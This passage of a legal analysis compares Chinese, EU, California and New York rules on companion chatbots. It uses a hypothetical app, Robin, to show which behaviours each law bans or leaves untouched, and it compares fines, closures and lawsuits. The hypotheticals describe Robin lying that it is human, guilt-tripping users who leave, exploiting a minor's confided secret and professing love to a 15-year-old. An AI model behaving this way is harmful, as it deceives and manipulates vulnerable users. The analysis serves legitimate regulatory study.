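| | 35 | Disclosure only, Art. 18 | Disclosure only, §22602(a) | Disclosure only, §1702 | Disclosure only, Art. 50(1) |
| Flatters | 15 | Limited, Art. 8(5) | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, Art. 5(1)(b) |
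| | 35 | Limited, Art. 8(5) | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, Art. 5(1)(a) |
| Offers romance and sex | 15 | Banned, Art. 14 | Limited, §22602(c)(3) | Untouched | Limited, Art. 5(1)(b) |
| | 35 | Limited, Art. 8(1) | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Pleads with users who leave | 15 | Banned, Art. 19 | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, Art. 5(1)(b) |
| | 35 | Banned, Art. 19 | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, Art. 5(1)(a) |
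| Lures users back | 15 | Limited, Arts. 10 and 14 | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, Art. 5(1)(b) |
| | 35 | Limited, Art. 10 | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, Art. 5(1)(a) |
| Exploits remembered secrets | 15 | Limited, Arts. 8(6) and 16 | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, Art. 5(1)(b) |
| | 35 | Limited, Arts. 8(6) and 16 | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, Art. 5(1)(a) |
| Gives no crisis referral | 15 | Banned, Art. 13 | Banned, §22602(b) | Banned, §1701 | Untouched |
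| | 35 | Banned, Art. 13 | Banned, §22602(b) | Banned, §1701 | Untouched |

California and New York leave five of the seven behaviors unrestricted for the woman, and New York protects the boy no more than it protects her. The EU rules are less strict than they look in the table, because every "limited" in the EU column depends on Article 5 of the AI Act. A regulator would have to show that significant harm had occurred or was likely before Robin had to change.

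The second table shows what changes for the boy in 2027. The Chinese and EU rules stay as they are. California's new rules require only "reasonable measures" against most of these behaviors, but a company that designed the behaviors into its product has not taken reasonable measures against them.

| Behavior toward the 15-year-old | California from 1 July 2027 (Adam's Law, §21812(d)) | New York from 1 January 2027 (2026 law, §1800(8)) |
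|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human | Banned, (5)(A)(vii) | Banned, (a) |
| Flatters | Limited, (5)(A)(xiii) | Banned, (d) |
| Offers romance and sex | Banned, (5)(A)(iii) and (x) | Banned, (b) and (l) |
| Pleads with users who leave | Banned, (5)(A)(vi) | Banned, (c) |
| Lures users back | Limited, (3)(A)(ii) and (5)(A)(vi) | Limited, (c) and (e) |
| Exploits remembered secrets | Limited, (3)(A)(i) | Banned, (f) |
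| Gives no crisis referral | Banned, (1) | Banned, §1701 of the 2025 law |

Neither California nor New York clearly forbids the unpredictable prize, so luring users back is only "limited" in both. California's notification rules would block Robin's message, and New York's ban on emotional appeals would force the company to rewrite it.

Nothing changes for the woman in either state if the company establishes that she is an adult. If it doesn't check ages, she gets most of the boy's protections, even if she doesn't want them.

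### Making an adult feel guilty for leaving

At eleven one evening the woman types "good night, I'm up at six", and Robin replies that everyone leaves. China's draft would have barred providers from obstructing users who wanted to log off. Article 19 of the final Measures, in the Japanese translation, adds that providers may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation, as Robin does here.

But the article applies when a user asks to exit, and "good night" may not count as asking. It mentions window controls, voice commands and typed keywords, and allows for other methods. Halfmoon's company could make "exit" the only keyword and argue that Robin was just answering a pleasantry. If regulators accepted this, the rule would be nearly useless, because hardly anyone says goodbye to a companion by typing a command. So Robin's reply is probably banned.

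As with the woman in Lyon, a few pleas are probably legal in the EU, but persistent pleading that makes the user ill may not be. Companion laws in California and New York don't restrict Robin's reply to an adult.

*As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action* (Gioino, 2026) reports that New York's 2026 law also protects users whose age the company hasn't confirmed. If the woman never takes an age check, Robin may not make emotional appeals to her, but it can't be her girlfriend either. If she passes the check to keep the romance, the company can bring back the guilt-inducing appeals too, and the law gives her no way to ask for the romance without them.

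The legislature had a reason to leave adults alone, since many would resent the state editing their private conversations. That reason is weaker for pleas to stay than for romance. People choose a romantic companion, but few would choose one that makes them feel bad about going to bed. In the farewell experiments described earlier, such replies kept adults talking too.

### A friend who becomes a boyfriend

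Suppose the company relabels Robin as a "best friend" for teenagers. After two weeks of late-night conversations, Robin tells the boy that it has fallen in love with him.

China's Article 14 bars companies from providing minors with virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. The company would say it had provided a friend. A regulator could answer that a friend who declares its love has become a partner, and would probably win, but they would be arguing about what kind of service Robin is. Adam's Law avoids that argument by covering any expression of romantic interest in a child, however the app labels the character. If Robin became romantic by accident, the company could defend itself by showing that it had tested how Robin behaves after weeks of conversation, not just in the first few minutes.

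New York's 2026 law would have stopped Robin on the first day because it forbids outputs that state or imply a personal relationship, such as friendship, with a minor.

In December 2026, none of these rules yet prevents Robin from telling a 15-year-old boy in either state that it loves him, as long as the exchange is romantic but not explicit. SB 243's rule on explicit content lapses on 1 January 2027, six months before California's new list applies.

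### A remembered confidence

In October the boy tells Robin that his father drinks. In December, when he is opening the app less often, Robin writes, "After what you told me about your dad, who else would understand?" Robin could have used the same memory to help him, by asking whether he had somewhere safe to go that evening.

The Chinese Measures treat the secret mainly as data. The boy can delete it, but Robin may mention it until he does. To call the message emotional manipulation under Article 8, a regulator would have to show that it led him to make an unreasonable decision that damaged his interests. Reopening the app may not qualify as such a decision.

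In California from July 2027, Robin won't carry the secret into later conversations unless a parent turns memory on, and the parent who controls that setting may be the father. Even with memory on, Robin isn't allowed to use the secret to claim a special understanding of the boy. The question about a safe place would probably be legal under the safety exception in GovBuddy's text of the law. New York's rule has no such exception and would block both messages.

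General privacy law helps a little. Xin Yanyan's comparison of Chinese and American rules, *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), notes that Californians can have personal information deleted and limit the use of sensitive information. New York has a child data law that covers 13- to 17-year-olds, who are not covered by the federal children's privacy law. But a boy who wants Robin to delete information about his father's drinking has to think of asking before Robin uses it against him.

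### A suicidal message at ten past two

At 2:10 one night, both users send Robin the same message: "I've decided. I won't be here in the morning." Who learns about the message depends on where the user lives.

In China, the company must recognize the danger, and Robin must write something calming and encourage the user to seek help. Because the message shows a clear threat to life, the company must also intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact another person. That person is the boy's guardian or, for the woman, the emergency contact she named when she registered. Article 13 doesn't require her permission for the call. Article 13 also sets no deadline in minutes and no next step if nobody picks up.

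In New York, the company must detect the message and refer the user to the 988 line or a similar service. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the crisis section of the 2025 law, doesn't require the company to contact anyone else, and neither does the 2026 law. The California rule in force in December 2026 has the same result for both users, and it will still apply to the woman after July 2027.

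The boy's case in California will then involve more steps:

1. Robin refers him to a crisis service.
2. The company determines whether the threat is credible and imminent.
3. If it is, the company notifies a parent through a linked account, gives the boy a direct connection to a crisis line, or does both. If it notifies a parent, it must tell him.
4. If the company learns that he has died or seriously harmed himself because of his conversations with Robin, it must notify a parent if it can and hasn't already done so.

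The fourth step means that California requires a company to tell parents only after the worst has happened. Some teenagers would stop confiding if their parents heard about every dark remark, but the legislature could have required companies to notify parents only in an emergency and kept the law's exception for children whom notification would put at serious risk.

The EU's AI Act requires neither a referral nor a call. Robin must disclose that it is an AI, and it may not manipulate the user into harming themselves. The Act would probably allow a sincere-sounding promise to stay until morning, although national laws might also apply.

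None of the four sets of rules expressly requires the company to call an ambulance or the police. Only China's rules bring another person into an adult's crisis, which could save someone who has stopped looking for help and won't dial a number. All four depend on the software detecting the message. The companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested rarely offered even a referral.

### What a violation against 1,000 minors would cost

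This comparison of penalties uses one example that violates every set of rules. For ten days, Halfmoon shows no AI notice, and Robin tells 1,000 minors, once each, that it is human. The example assumes that all 1,000 live where the law being compared applies, that the company knows their ages, and that nobody's life or health suffers. The company earns $40 million a year worldwide and counts as a small or medium-sized business in the EU. Where the penalty depends on the number of violations, each minor counts as one.

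| Rule | How it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| China, Article 30 | Per case, if it is serious or the company refuses to correct it | Up to 100,000 yuan, about $15,000 |
| New York, 2025 law | $15,000 per day | Up to $150,000 |
| California, SB 243 | At least $1,000 for each injured user who sues | $1 million if all 1,000 sue and win the minimum |
| EU, Article 50 | 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1.2 million |
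| California, Adam's Law, from July 2027 | $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Up to $5 million or $15 million |
| New York, 2026 law, from January 2027 | $25,000 per violation | Up to $25 million |

The maximum penalty depends more on what each law counts than on the amounts it sets. If Robin lied to 10,000 minors instead of 1,000, the maximum would rise to $150 million under Adam's Law and $250 million under New York's 2026 law, while the Chinese, EU and older New York maximums would not change.

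It is debatable what counts as one violation in New York. The company would argue that one design feature is one violation, which would cut the maximum penalty to $25,000. But the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) makes it illegal to provide such a feature to "a covered user", which favors counting one violation per child. In California, a prosecutor could treat the missing notice and the lie as two violations and double the total.

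Courts and regulators seldom impose the maximum on a first offender. The European Commission tells national authorities to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how far the company cooperated and whether the breach was intentional, a factor that would count against Halfmoon.

### Fines, closures and lawsuits

Closure would hurt Halfmoon far more than a $15,000 fine, which is small next to its annual revenue of $40 million. If all of that revenue came from China and regulators shut the app for 30 days, the company would lose about $3.3 million, more than 200 times the fine. Regulators could do this without going to court first. App stores must also act against apps that break the rules. If a store removed Halfmoon, existing users could keep using it at first, but new users could not download it there.

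The expected cost also depends on how likely enforcement is. A one-in-ten chance of that closure would cost Halfmoon $330,000 on average, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of New York's full $25 million would cost it $250,000. Nobody has published the real odds of either, and no regulator has a long record under these laws. But the threat of a closure that officials can carry out in days probably changes a small company's behavior more than a larger penalty that takes years in court.

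New York can also close a chatbot, according to the Associated Press, though the attorney general needs a court order. Under the 2026 law, a company can't use its terms of service to make users waive their protection, and a court can hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability. Halfmoon's owners therefore couldn't avoid liability just by putting Robin in an empty subsidiary. They could still put the company into bankruptcy, and then the state might collect very little.

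Adam's Law gives prosecutors a reason to sue, because the penalty goes to the office that brings the case, or to a state enforcement fund if the attorney general brings it. A city attorney could win $15 million from Halfmoon but couldn't get an injunction requiring it to change Robin. Only the attorney general, or a child who has suffered actual harm, can ask for one.

The main advantage of private suits is that they don't depend on officials taking an interest. They would be a weak response to Robin's lie. If 20 of the 1,000 minors sued under SB 243 and each won the minimum, the company would pay $20,000 plus legal fees, less than New York's maximum penalty for two days. But suits over a death can lead to large damages and force a company to hand over internal documents. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while facing such suits, before SB 243 took effect.

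### Does American law still defend procedure and individual choice?

Xin argues that American and Chinese law start from different ideas of the user. In her account, American law treats companion AI as a neutral tool and its user as a rational individual who decides how close the relationship becomes and lives with the consequences. The state steps in only in extreme cases such as suicide, and otherwise relies on notices and lawsuits. Chinese law treats the user as vulnerable and as part of a family and a society, and requires companies to build social values into the product. She compared China's December 2025 draft with SB 243 and New York's 2025 law, so her conclusion predates the American laws of 2026.

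The first table largely supports her on those two American laws. Her best evidence is what happened to SB 243's clause on unpredictable rewards. She reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the clause, arguing that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough for the government to intervene. She adds that American courts have treated computer code and the way platforms select content as protected speech, which makes it harder to regulate a product's design.

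But a deleted clause is better evidence of who won a negotiation than of what a country believes. Many American legislators already saw young users as vulnerable in 2025. That autumn, California's legislature also passed the much stricter AB 1064, and only the governor's veto stopped it.

Her description no longer holds for minors under the 2026 laws. New York forbids chatbots to simulate friendship with a child or encourage the child to withdraw from other people. California requires companies to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, and gives parents control of the settings. Both states treat a child's ties to real people as worth protecting, even if the child would rather talk to Robin. Gioino reports that at the signing, Governor Hochul condemned chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told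 the Associated Press that states were moving beyond notices and crisis protocols to regulating how chatbots work.

For adults, Xin is still mostly right. Once the woman has proved her age, New York lets Robin flatter her, claim to love her and beg her not to go, as long as it shows a notice and has a crisis protocol. California's rules are much the same. Within the United States, the rules now favor individual choice for users aged 18 and over and social protection for younger users.

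China's final text also differs from the draft she studied. The government dropped two of the provisions that best supported her argument: the human takeover in a suicidal crisis and the ban on imitating older people's relatives. It added a ban on virtual partners for minors and a rule against excessive catering, which reflect social values at least as much. Adults may still have a virtual partner, so Chinese law leaves some room for individual choice too.

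"Social values" in Xin's argument also covers two quite different aims. One is to protect people's relationships, which American states now do for children, and the other is political. The Measures forbid content that goes against "socialist core values" and require training data to conform to them. Neither American law has similar rules, and the First Amendment would almost certainly prohibit them.

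Procedure is not especially American either, since Adam's Law requires risk assessments, documented measures and audits, and China requires safety assessments and annual reviews. The clearer difference is in who acts on these assessments. A Chinese company must send its assessment to a regulator that can order it to stop. A Californian company keeps its risk assessment to itself unless someone has reason to demand it, and the state must persuade a judge before it can impose a penalty. Xin's contrast between administrative supervision and enforcement through the courts therefore fits the new laws better than her contrast between values and choice.
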